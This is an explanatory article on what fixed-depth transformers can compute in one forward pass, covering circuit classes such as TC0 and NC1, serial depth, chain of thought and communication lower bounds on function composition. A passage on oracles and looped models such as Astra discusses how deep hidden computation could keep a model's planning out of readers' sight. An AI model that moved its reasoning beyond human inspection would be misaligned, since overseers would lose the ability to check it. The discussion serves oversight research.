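# Problems that fixed-depth networks cannot answer without serial computation

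## Serial steps, parallel work and the single forward pass

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, running its input through a fixed number of layers for each piece. A model that answers immediately therefore has a fixed number of steps, however hard the question. Some problems appear to need more steps than that because each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors do not help. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take, has terms for such problems and theorems about them, but several of its central claims remain unproved.

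Two tasks can require about the same amount of work but differ in how much of it can be done in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, many of which can happen at the same time. 500 people can each add a pair, then 250 people can add pairs of the results, and after 10 rounds a single sum remains. The second task uses 1,000 numbered boxes, each holding a slip with the number of another box. A person starts at box 1, goes to the box whose number is on the slip, and repeats this 1,000 times. This takes 1,000 lookups, and a helper can't go ahead because nobody knows the next box until someone has read the current slip.

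The *total work*, or number of operations, is about 1,000 in both tasks. *Depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another, which is 10 for the sum and 1,000 for the boxes. *Width* is the number of operations that can run at the same time in each step, which is up to 500 additions for the sum and one lookup for the boxes. Following the slips is an example of *serial computation*, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

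The boxes have a shortcut, however. Suppose every box is open and has its own helper. Each helper reads the slip, then looks in the box it points to, to learn where two steps lead. From those notes the helpers can work out where four steps lead, then eight. About 10 rounds cover all 1,000 steps, but take roughly 10,000 lookups instead of 1,000. So the obvious method can be far deeper than the problem requires, and most of the theory below is an attempt to find out when that happens.

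### Depth inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer updates the vectors in two stages. In the *attention* stage, every position takes in a weighted average of information from other positions, with more weight on the more relevant ones. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of what transformers can compute, treats the number of layers as constant regardless of input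 length. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but hardly any serial steps.

A forward pass gets slightly deeper as the input gets longer. Each layer takes several elementary steps, because attention adds up contributions from many tokens, and summing *n* terms takes about log₂ *n* rounds of parallel addition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts depth in elementary steps for Google's Gemma 3 models. At maximum input length, it gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The true depths could be lower, since somebody might find a shallower way to compute the same function.

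What does a bigger model gain? Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and an input of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

With *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. Doubling *d* roughly quadruples the number of weights in the layers but raises the steps per layer only to 86. The larger model does far more work per pass and can store far more, but its chain of dependent steps is only 5% longer. A model with more parameters can even have fewer serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on a 28-layer design with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of which are used for any one token, and got 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter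 Gemma 3.

A model can take more serial steps by writing text, but making it wider adds none. Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. Once the model has written a token, that token joins the input of the next pass and enters at the first layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early one only by this route. A *chain of thought*, intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back before it answers, uses this route repeatedly. To follow the slips, the model can write down each box number and look up the next one in a fresh pass. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare reading with writing for a model with 96 layers. It reads 32,768 tokens in 96 layer-steps because it handles all positions together, but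 it needs 32,768 × 96, or 3,145,728, layer-steps to write the same number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of a single pass in openly published models has grown slowly in recent years, and that most of the additional steps have come from written reasoning.

Some newer models use looped transformers, which send their vectors through the same layers several times before writing anything, so *k* loops of the whole network multiply its depth by *k*. OpenAI used the technique in part of its Astra model, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*. In a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping on that scale changes the depth only by a constant factor. The argument about fixed depth would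 fail only for a design whose number of hidden steps grew with the size of the problem.

### Circuits and complexity classes

To prove results about depth, theorists replace the network with a simpler object called a *Boolean circuit*, a set of gates joined by wires without loops. Each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires. The circuit's size is the number of gates, which corresponds to total work, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem for every length *n* requires a family of circuits, which a simple program must be able to generate. Theorists then study how size and depth grow with *n*.

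Every class in the table limits circuit size to a polynomial in *n*, so size grows no faster than some fixed power such as *n*³. Without that limit, depth would barely restrict what a circuit can compute, because the circuit could contain a lookup table with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

| Class | Depth allowed | Gates | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Adding two *n*-bit numbers |
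| TC0 | Constant | The same, plus majority gates | Deciding whether most of *n* bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Proportional to log *n* | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Finding the net effect of *n* shuffles of five cups |
| NC | Some fixed power of log *n* | As for NC1 | Following *n* slips through *n* boxes |
| P | Any depth that polynomial size permits | As for NC1 | Finding the output of a given circuit |

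Addition belongs in the lowest row of this hierarchy, even though schoolchildren carry digits from column to column. In binary, a carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right holds two 1s and every column in between holds at least one 1. A circuit can check all of those possibilities in parallel. Tracking the cups takes more depth, but two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in the same way until one shuffle remains. P is more familiar as the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

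The example for P is the *circuit value problem*, which is to compute a circuit's output from its description and input bits. The obvious method sorts the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed it, then evaluates them in order. This takes little total work. Yet the problem is *P-complete*, which means that any instance of a problem in P can be translated into an instance of this one, and the translation is itself easy to run in parallel. The translation unrolls a computer's run into a circuit with one band of gates for each time step, and each band computes the contents of memory from the band before. The circuit's output is then the program's output. A method that evaluated all circuits at NC depth would therefore solve every problem in P at NC depth, and few theorists believe that such a method exists.

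The shortcut for the cups fails here because the summaries become too large. Any run of shuffles, however long, amounts to one of 120 rearrangements, but a summary of half a circuit has to give the result for every setting of the wires that enter it, and *n* wires have 2ⁿ settings. Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* when it lies outside NC (they write TC for the same class). They suggest a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if its natural solution is a long chain of dependent steps, as in circuit value. The boxes and the cups look like such chains too, yet both parallelize, so a candidate found by this rule still needs a proof of P-completeness or some other argument.

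Each class in the table contains the one above it, but mathematicians have proved only one of the four to be strictly larger than the class it follows. TC0 is larger than AC0 because it contains majority, which Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 is not in AC0. Researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, NC1 smaller than NC, and NC smaller than P, and decades of attempts to show otherwise have failed. Liu and colleagues rely on one of these beliefs when they place the shuffling problem outside TC0. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

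Statements of this kind now need a date, because on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes both proofs. They show that the permanent, a polynomial similar to the determinant, has no polynomial-size circuits built from additions and multiplications. This result concerns the size of algebraic circuits and does not separate TC0 from P.

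These classes matter for language models because one forward pass, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with an idealized form of attention recognize exactly the problems in P when they can write a polynomial number of tokens. So if TC0 and P differ, transformers can solve the circuit value problem in general with written reasoning but not in a single pass.

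The qualifier "in general" matters because the theorems describe the worst case, the hardest inputs of each size as the size grows without limit. A fixed network may handle every circuit small enough to come up in practice, and a parallel method may solve most ordinary inputs or get close enough to the right answer. The theorems also concern *expressivity*, what some setting of the weights could compute, rather than *learnability*, what training leads a model to compute. A wrong answer can come from too few layers, but also from a solution the network could express but did not learn, from training data that left the case out, or from a problem that requires too much total work for any machine. Having the model write out more steps is an obvious remedy only when the cause is too few layers.

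### Serial computation, search and planning

People often speak of hard thinking as if it were one thing, and for present purposes it is at least three. Long division is serial: each digit of the answer needs the remainder that the previous digit left. It explores no alternatives to speak of and pursues no aim beyond finishing the procedure. (Division itself is not inherently serial. Beame, Cook and Hoover found circuits of logarithmic depth for it in 1984.)

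*Runtime search* means generating and testing candidate answers when the question is asked. Opening a lock with 10,000 possible codes is pure search, and 10,000 people with copies of the lock could finish in one step. Liu and colleagues accept that for problems that need exponentially many trials, the main difficulty is the total work rather than the depth. Many tasks combine search with serial steps. In a hard Sudoku, Liu and colleagues' example of a deep problem, the consequences of a guess unfold one after another, but different people can pursue different guesses.

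*Planning* toward a goal means choosing actions for their expected effect on that goal. It may involve searching over possible actions and predicting step by step what each would lead to, though a well-practised response can serve a goal without either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. They cite a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding the best course of action in a Markov decision process is P-complete. A Markov decision process is a standard model of an environment in which actions have partly random results and earn rewards. The same paper also shows that the problem parallelizes well when the result of every action is certain. The obstacle therefore depends on the kind of environment, and P-completeness describes only the worst case.

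A system can also do most of the computation during training so that each later answer requires little, which is called *amortization*. If the 1,000 boxes never change, someone can work out once where 1,000 steps lead from each box, and every later question takes a single lookup. But if each question comes with its own set of slips, there are 1,000 to the power 1,000 possible sets, too many to store in a table. Training can still teach the model a general method, but the model then has to carry out the method's steps after each question arrives.

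An *oracle*, a system proposed in AI safety that would only answer questions, may still have to search and plan to answer well, even though part of its appeal is that a system that takes no actions seems not to need plans. If a user asks for the cheapest way to manufacture a drug, and training has not already covered the case, a good answer may require the system to generate many sequences of actions, predict where each leads and compare them against a goal. The depth of a forward pass affects where that happens. A shallow network has to put long chains of dependent steps into its written reasoning, where people can try to read them, while a deeply looped one could keep more of them out of sight. Several of the safety researchers Kahn interviewed feared that Astra's design would lead other companies to extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

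## Why a fixed-depth transformer is a constant-depth circuit

A fairly short proof establishes the TC0 limit on a single forward pass. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows how to convert any transformer, whatever its weights, into a circuit with the same output. The circuit's depth is the same for every input length. It uses AND, OR and NOT gates, plus threshold gates, which check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a threshold gate that checks whether more than half of its inputs are 1.

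### Building the circuit

The construction's main assumption is that, on an input of *n* tokens, each vector inside the network fits into O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most *c* log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*. That is enough to specify any position in the text but far too little to store the whole text.

A function of *c* log₂ *n* bits fits in a lookup table with *n*ᶜ rows, which is polynomial in *n*. With 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, each vector has 20 bits and the table has *n*² = 1,048,576 rows. In the circuit, each row gets an AND gate that outputs 1 only when the input matches that row. Each output bit gets an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the rows where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates on the inputs, the circuit has depth 3 for any function.

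One transformer layer then becomes five stages:

1. For every pair of positions, a table takes the two vectors and gives the attention score. All *n*² tables work at the same time, at depth 3.
2. For each position, an adder sums its *n* scores.
3. A table divides each score by that sum and multiplies the matching vector by the result, at depth 3.
4. An adder sums the *n* weighted vectors.
5. A table does the work of the feed-forward network, and of anything else that acts on one position, at depth 3.

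The adders are the only part of the circuit that needs threshold gates. They can't be tables, because a sum depends on all *n* positions and the table would need more than 2ⁿ rows. To add 1,000 whole numbers, the circuit lines them up in binary and uses threshold gates to count the 1s in each column. Each count is at most 1,000, so it fits in 10 bits. Shifted into the right columns, the bits of these counts form just 10 numbers with the same total as the original 1,000, and a few more rows of gates can add those. The number of rows of gates doesn't depend on *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal convert the network's floating-point numbers to whole numbers before adding them, and round once at the end.

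If an adder has depth *a*, a layer has depth 9 + 2*a*. For *L* layers, plus a table that turns each token into its first vector, the total is

depth = 3 + (9 + 2*a*) × *L*

and *n* appears nowhere in it. The size is polynomial, so the circuits are in TC0. More exactly they are in *uniform* TC0, which means that a single program with about log *n* bits of memory can write out the circuit for every input length. Without that condition, someone could wire a ready-made answer into the circuit for each length, and the family could "solve" problems that no computer program can.

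The recipe covers a single forward pass, so it no longer applies once the model reads its own output. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a chain of thought of only O(log *n*) tokens does not change the complexity class, because the model could write only polynomially many such texts and a circuit can check them all in parallel.

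The limit is fairly tight. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer with 2*d* layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth *d* when the prompt contains a description of that circuit. Their follow-up, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), tightened the bound. As a consequence, simple formulas can turn any prompt into two whole numbers such that one bit of their quotient is the transformer's yes-or-no answer. In that sense, a forward pass is no harder than dividing one very large number by another.

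### How many bits each number gets

Real models usually store numbers in 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length. The log-precision theorem lets precision grow with *n* because any fixed precision is eventually too coarse for a model to spread attention evenly over its input. A model that attends equally to *n* tokens gives each a weight of 1/*n*, which rounds to zero when *n* is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary 16-bit format can spread attention evenly over about 10⁸ tokens, and an 8-bit format over about 2,000. Up to such lengths a fixed-precision model has enough precision, and the log-precision theorem describes it better.

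Transformers are even more limited if their numerical precision stays constant as the input grows. Li and colleagues proved that such transformers compute only functions in AC0, whose circuits cannot tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. Their proof analyzes a running total that the machine rounds after every addition. The total has a fixed number of possible values, and adding the same amount to two totals never reverses their order. Repeatedly adding the same amount can therefore raise the total until it stops changing, but can't make it alternate between two values, as it would need to do to track odd and even.

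The same paper points to a gap in the TC0 proof. Merrill and Sabharwal's adders compute an exact sum and round it once, but real hardware rounds at each step, so the order of the additions affects the result. Li and colleagues closed the gap for fixed-point numbers but left it open for log-precision floating-point numbers. To gain extra power from this gap, the network would have to compute with its own rounding errors, which would be strange.

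*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers remain in TC0 even at much higher precision, with polynomially many bits per number (for instance, *n*²). Lookup tables would be far too large, so Chiang relied on the fact that TC0 circuits can multiply and divide very long integers. The trouble that networks have with multiplication must therefore have a cause other than the limits of TC0. For the sums, Chiang sorted the terms into blocks of similar magnitude and showed that only the two largest blocks can affect the rounded result.

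In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that receive extra filler symbols after the input, which serve as scratch space for parallel work. With constant precision, these models solve exactly the problems in AC0, and with log *n* bits or more, exactly those in TC0. Polynomial width does not let them solve more, provided each position has enough bits to record where it is, and models using either of the two main theoretical versions of attention can solve the same problems. Models without the filler can do no more than padded ones, so widening an ordinary model does not take it out of TC0. Compressing the weights to a few bits does not lower the class either, because only the intermediate values need the precision.

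### Tracking five cups

The best-known candidate for a problem just outside TC0 is keeping track of shuffled cups. Suppose that cups A to E stand in places 1 to 5 and someone makes four swaps:

| Places swapped | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

We can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs instead of working down the rows one at a time. The first two swaps together move the cup in place 1 to place 3, and the last two move the cup in place 3 to place 5, so A ends in place 5.

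Longer lists need more rounds of merging, however, and a TC0 circuit has a fixed number of rounds. Its threshold gates add the ability to count, but counting the swaps doesn't preserve their order, which affects the final arrangement. If the first two swaps are exchanged, the cups end up as C A B D E instead of B C A D E, even though each swap still occurs once. If the moves only rotated a ring of five cups, threshold gates could find the final arrangement by adding up the rotations.

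Lookup tables help a little. For *n* = 1 million shuffles, a table with *n*² rows (a trillion) can merge five at a time, since five shuffles have 120⁵, or about 25 billion, combinations. The job then takes nine rounds. For a billion shuffles, a table with *n*² rows can merge eight at a time, and the job takes ten rounds. The number of rounds grows very slowly but without limit, and no known method keeps it bounded.

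The evidence that no such method exists comes from a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The *S5 word problem* is to decide whether a list of these rearrangements, applied in order, returns every object to its starting place. Barrington showed that this problem is NC1-complete, so a very shallow circuit can translate any question in NC1 into a list of these rearrangements.

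Four conditional swaps can compute the AND of two bits, *x* and *y*, by changing the order of the cups exactly when both bits are 1. The first swaps places 1 and 2 if *x* is 1, the second swaps places 2 and 3 if *y* is 1, and the third and fourth repeat the first two. If either bit is 0, any swaps that remain are identical and cancel, so the cups stay in the order A B C D E. If both bits are 1, the cups finish as C A B D E.

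In a longer formula, the result of one AND must feed into the next. Barrington handled this with shuffles that send all five cups around a single loop, arranged in the same pattern of doing one, doing the other, undoing the first, and undoing the second. If the two shuffles are chosen suitably, the result is again a loop of five, so the pattern can nest to any depth. The theorem needs five cups because with four or fewer, a few levels of nesting always cancel to no movement. Each level of the formula makes the list at most four times longer, so a formula of depth log₂ *n* needs at most *n*² shuffles.

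If constant-depth threshold circuits could track the cups, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Models that could not write down intermediate arrangements mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one of five numbers at random, even when training included those arrangements as extra targets. Models that wrote them down solved the task. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow models trained with the same kind of extra targets did well at moderate lengths without writing down intermediate results. The theory predicts this contrast, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can fail in training even if some setting of its weights would solve the task.

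### What else falls outside

Other exclusions depend on different conjectures, some of which are safer. The table also uses the class L, which contains the problems a computer can solve with only enough memory for a few pointers into its input. L lies between NC1 and NC.

| Problem | Outside uniform TC0 if |
|---|---|
| The S5 word problem; finding whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
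| Graph connectivity: finding whether a path joins two points in a network | TC0 ≠ L |
| Circuit evaluation; finding whether a given grammar generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
| Satisfiability: finding whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |
| The permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s | (already proved) |

Chiang notes that a transformer can check that the brackets match in a formula like the one in the first row, but that under the usual conjecture it cannot work out in general whether the formula is true. Following slips from box to box is the case of graph connectivity where every point has only one outgoing edge.

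Because the classes nest, TC0 ≠ NC1 would imply the other conditions in the table, but they would not imply it. Even if somebody found a constant-depth method for the cups, circuit evaluation might still have none. The cups are the simplest example, but circuit evaluation is the safer one because its hardness depends on a weaker assumption.

The last row does not depend on a conjecture. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that a strict version of uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that log-precision transformers fall within that version. But the permanent is a poor test of depth. Computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, and every known exact method takes exponential total work, so it would be hard even for a machine with unlimited depth. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists, even after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, according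 to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Satisfiability is a poor test for the same reason. The first three rows are the useful ones for judging what extra serial steps could make possible.

### Long inputs, hard inputs and missing proofs

Every entry in the table concerns exact answers on inputs that grow without limit, so a network may still track the cups perfectly up to some length that depends on its depth. A model can also be right most of the time without solving the problem exactly. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) split random bits into groups of three, took the majority of each group, and repeated this on the results until one bit remained. This problem is in NC1, and nobody knows whether it is in TC0. A four-layer transformer predicted the final bit correctly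 79.7% of the time with 27 input bits and 68.4% with 729. A simpler network given only the overall share of 1s scored 80.0% and 68.3%, so the transformer had apparently learned to count the 1s and ignore how the bits were grouped.

With 27 or 81 bits, training on the intermediate votes as well brought the transformer close to perfect. At those sizes, then, the cause of failure was what training had led the network to learn, and not a lack of layers. Someone who saw only the first set of scores, and knew the theorem, could easily have blamed depth. (Typical inputs are not always easier. Merrill and Sabharwal note that for some problems complexity theorists have shown that even approximate answers are hard.)

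Known lower bounds on threshold circuits are very weak. According to Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022), the best ones for explicit functions at depths above two rule out only circuits with about *n*^(1+γ) wires, where γ is a positive number that shrinks exponentially as depth increases. TC0 allows any polynomial number of wires, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰. This gap may be smaller than it looks, since Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that bounds of this form would separate TC0 from NC1 if they held for an NC1-complete problem and γ shrank slowly enough, but no one has proved such bounds.

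Theorists have proved stronger results for monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates or negative weights, so changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Yao, and later Håstad and Goldmann, proved that removing a single level of depth from these circuits can force exponential size. As Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar stress, the result does not apply to transformers, because transformers have negative weights. Some of the functions that are hard for monotone circuits also have much shallower circuits when negation is allowed, so a problem that appears to need many layers may not need them.

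### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limitations, an idea they call the *parallelism tradeoff* and label speculative. Transformers are practical to train at a huge scale because they process all positions of a text together. If Merrill and Sabharwal are right, this same property keeps a single pass shallow, and another design that trains as fast would have the same weakness.

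The best support is the proof itself, which uses almost nothing specific to transformers. Its tables can hold any scoring function and any feed-forward network. The proof needs only a fixed number of stages that each do something simple at every position or add up many terms, so it would also work for other designs with those features. Svete and colleagues' findings also support this, since adding depth changed the class but changing the width or the type of attention did not.

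Their results also show that a model can get past TC0 by being only slightly less parallel. If a padded transformer repeats its layers about log *n* times, it can solve graph connectivity and every problem in NC1, including the cups. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is only about 20, so such a model would still be highly parallel by ordinary standards. The tradeoff is therefore strict only for designs whose number of steps does not grow with *n*. But Svete and colleagues show that repeating the layers any fixed power of log *n* times keeps the model inside NC, so if NC and P differ, a model that solves circuit evaluation in general must be far less parallel.

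## Limits on composing functions that need no unproved conjecture

Almost every impossibility result in the previous section depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than some other class. A second kind of proof avoids such conjectures by counting bits instead of gates. In each layer, attention can bring a position only so many numbers from the rest of the text, each of limited precision, and therefore only so many bits. If the answer depends on more bits than that, the layer cannot produce it, even if every other part of the network could compute any function.

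The test problem is *function composition*. The prompt contains a table for a function *g*, a table for a function *f* and an input *x*, and the model must return *f*(*g*(*x*)). In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) give the example of a prompt that lists people's mothers, then people's professions, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother.

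### One layer and three people

An attention layer has several *heads*, which each compute their own weighted average of the input. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer with *H* heads, each of which outputs *d* numbers of *p* bits, cannot answer every composition question about tables with *n* entries if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

The right side is the size of the table for *f* in bits, since each of its *n* entries takes log₂ *n* bits. The left side is the most bits the layer can carry from that table to the position that outputs the answer.

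In the proof, Faye knows *f*, Grace knows *g*, and Xavier has to give *f*(*g*(*x*)). All three know *x*. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message, but they can't talk to each other and Xavier can't reply. Grace's message can be any length, so she can send *g*(*x*). Faye doesn't know *g*(*x*), so she can't tell which entry in her table of *f* Xavier will need and has to send the whole table. With *n* = 4 there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so at least two tables share a message. Those tables differ in some entry, and if *g*(*x*) points to it, Xavier can't know which answer is right.

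An attention layer works under the same restrictions. At the query position, each head adds up the weighted vectors from all tokens and divides by the sum of the weights. Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens each contribute a separate part to both sums. Faye can compute her part from her own table and the query token, which gives *d* numbers for the first sum and one for the second. Over *H* heads, with *p* bits per number, her message is *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits long. A layer that always composed correctly would therefore let Faye succeed with a message shorter than the task requires. The argument fails for two layers, because Xavier would know *g*(*x*) after the first round and could ask Faye for a single entry in the second.

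Peng and colleagues remark that their proof really shows the impossibility of evaluating *f*, since *g* plays very little part in it. The same reasoning covers a prompt that lists the birthplaces of famous people and then asks where Einstein was born, provided the answer must appear at the last token. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends heavily on the layout. If each name and its value share a position, and the query token is the name itself, one head with vectors of four numbers can do the lookup. If the name and value are neighbouring tokens, a single layer needs *Hdp* of order *N* log *N* for a vocabulary of *N* tokens, but two small layers are enough. One layer therefore has difficulty when it must combine two pieces of information before the lookup can begin.

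In the formal definition, *d* is the length of one head's output, which is only 128 in a typical model with 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers. With *H* = 32 and *p* = 16, the left side is then 66,048, and the theorem applies to tables of about 5,300 entries or more. Two tables of that size, at seven tokens per entry, take about 75,000 tokens, which many current models can accept, so the theorem limits a single layer at realistic sizes. If *d* is instead taken to be the full vector length of 4,096, the left side is about 2.1 million and the theorem applies only from about 124,000 entries.

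The guaranteed error starts near zero at that point. For random tables, it is at least

(*n* log₂ *n* − *H*(*d* + 1)*p*) / (3*n* log₂ *n*)

which never exceeds one third. With 10,000 entries and the smaller value of *d*, it is 17%. The best possible scheme for Faye would be wrong at most about 50% of the time, since she could send as many entries as fit and leave out the rest. Tables with a pattern are easier. If there were only two professions, Faye could send one bit per person, and the theorem would apply only above about 66,000 people. Finer numbers would not rescue a single layer, however: *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses a different method to prove limits on composition that hold even when every number has unlimited precision.

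### Adding layers

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limit of this kind for models with more than one layer. The limit applies to *decoders*, the usual text-generating transformers.

Their task is more complicated than plain composition. It is like routing a parcel through *L* depots in turn. The first table gives the first move from each starting point. Each later table gives the next move for every combination of a depot and a routing code, and every move has its own code. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use, then the starting point, then all the codes.

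Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with *L* layers cannot always find the parcel's destination if

*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *n* is now the number of tokens in the whole prompt. With *L* + 1 layers, a small model can do it. The first layer brings the starting point to the last position, and each further layer looks up one move. This model needs a fixed number of heads, and *d* and *p* need to grow only as a power of log *n*.

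This limit depends on the rule that a decoder's tokens can attend only to earlier tokens. The third table comes before the second in the prompt, so without the codes, a single layer could look up the next destination of every parcel in the second table at once. This would merge the two tables, as with the helpers' notes and the boxes. But the entries in the second table have no access to the codes, and there are too many possible codes for an entry to store a result for each. In an *encoder*, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other, the codes would be available to the entries and the tables could be merged in pairs, so about log *L* layers would be enough.

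The proof again divides the prompt among people who exchange messages, this time with one round per layer. At each round, it picks messages that a large share of the possible inputs produce and discards the other inputs. There are so many possible tables that a huge number remain after every round. By the end, the last position has received the same messages for many versions of the final table it needs. There are too many versions for them all to agree on every entry the parcel might reach, so the model must give a wrong answer for at least one.

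Chen and colleagues could prove this, although nobody can show that TC0 differs from P, because their theorem makes a smaller claim. For any fixed *L*, the task is within TC0, and a small model with one more layer can do it easily. The theorem also relies on the decoder's restriction, and Chen and colleagues show that a comparable bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits. Even for decoders, it appears to be open whether such a bound holds for plain composition without the extra codes, according to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025).

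The theorem also gives a proof that chain of thought helps. A small one-layer model can solve the parcel task in *L* written steps by writing down the depot after each move, because every new token can attend to the codes and all the tables, while a small model with *L* layers can't solve it without written steps. Earlier arguments for this benefit needed a conjecture such as TC0 ≠ P.

The benefit depends on being able to reread the tables. *State-space models*, an alternative to transformers, read the prompt once and keep a running summary of fixed size. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on function composition for these models that holds even if they write any number of steps after the prompt ends. Steps written while the model is still reading the prompt can remove this limit.

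### Does the multi-layer bound exclude any real model?

For a prompt of one million tokens, the threshold for *Hdp* is about 2.4 at *L* = 1 and 1.06 at *L* = 2. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model released in 2024, has an *Hdp* of 65,536. Even if it had only one layer, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 10⁷⁷ tokens, or about 10¹²³³ with two layers. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that the minimum for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, is roughly 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. The theorem does not rule out function composition by any real model at a prompt length that anyone could run, so Kurtulush treats it as a motivation for experiments rather than a prediction.

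These numbers probably reflect the limits of the proof more than the limits of transformers. At *L* = 1, the parcel task is a single lookup. Peng and colleagues' argument shows that one layer of this size fails from about 5,300 entries, while the general theorem shows this only from 10⁷⁷ tokens. The real limits for deeper transformers may also be far lower than the formula gives, but this proof can't locate them. Bounds for other designs weaken much more slowly with depth. Zubić and colleagues found that a state-space model with *L* layers needs a summary of at least order *N*/*L*³ bits, counted as *d*²*p*, to compose *L* + 3 functions on *N* items.

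Like the circuit results, the theorem covers only the worst case. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) proves a limit that also holds for random inputs. It applies to *sparse attention*, in which each position reads only *k* selected tokens. The task is to compute an address from bits scattered through the prompt, then look up the entry at that address in a table. Two layers of ordinary attention can do this perfectly, but if *k* is small enough, a sparse model with a fixed number of layers does hardly better than guessing.

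Ding suggests that this weakness may help explain why open-weight models, many of which use sparse attention, have fallen further behind closed ones, but another result in the paper makes that doubtful. Ding also proves that a sparse model can solve the task exactly when *k*^(*L*−1) exceeds the size of the table. DeepSeek's models select about 2,048 tokens from a context of 128,000, so three layers would be enough, and these models have many more.

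Models fail at composition even on prompts far too short for the multi-layer theorem to explain the failures. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports scores, where 1 is perfect, for questions about supplied text. When a model had to combine two facts and answer directly, its score was 0.57 at a context length of 500 and 0.10 at 10,000. For questions that needed one fact, it fell only from 0.98 to 0.76. Written reasoning raised the two-fact scores to 1.00 and 0.47. The extra serial steps helped, but the remaining drop shows that length itself also lowered the scores.

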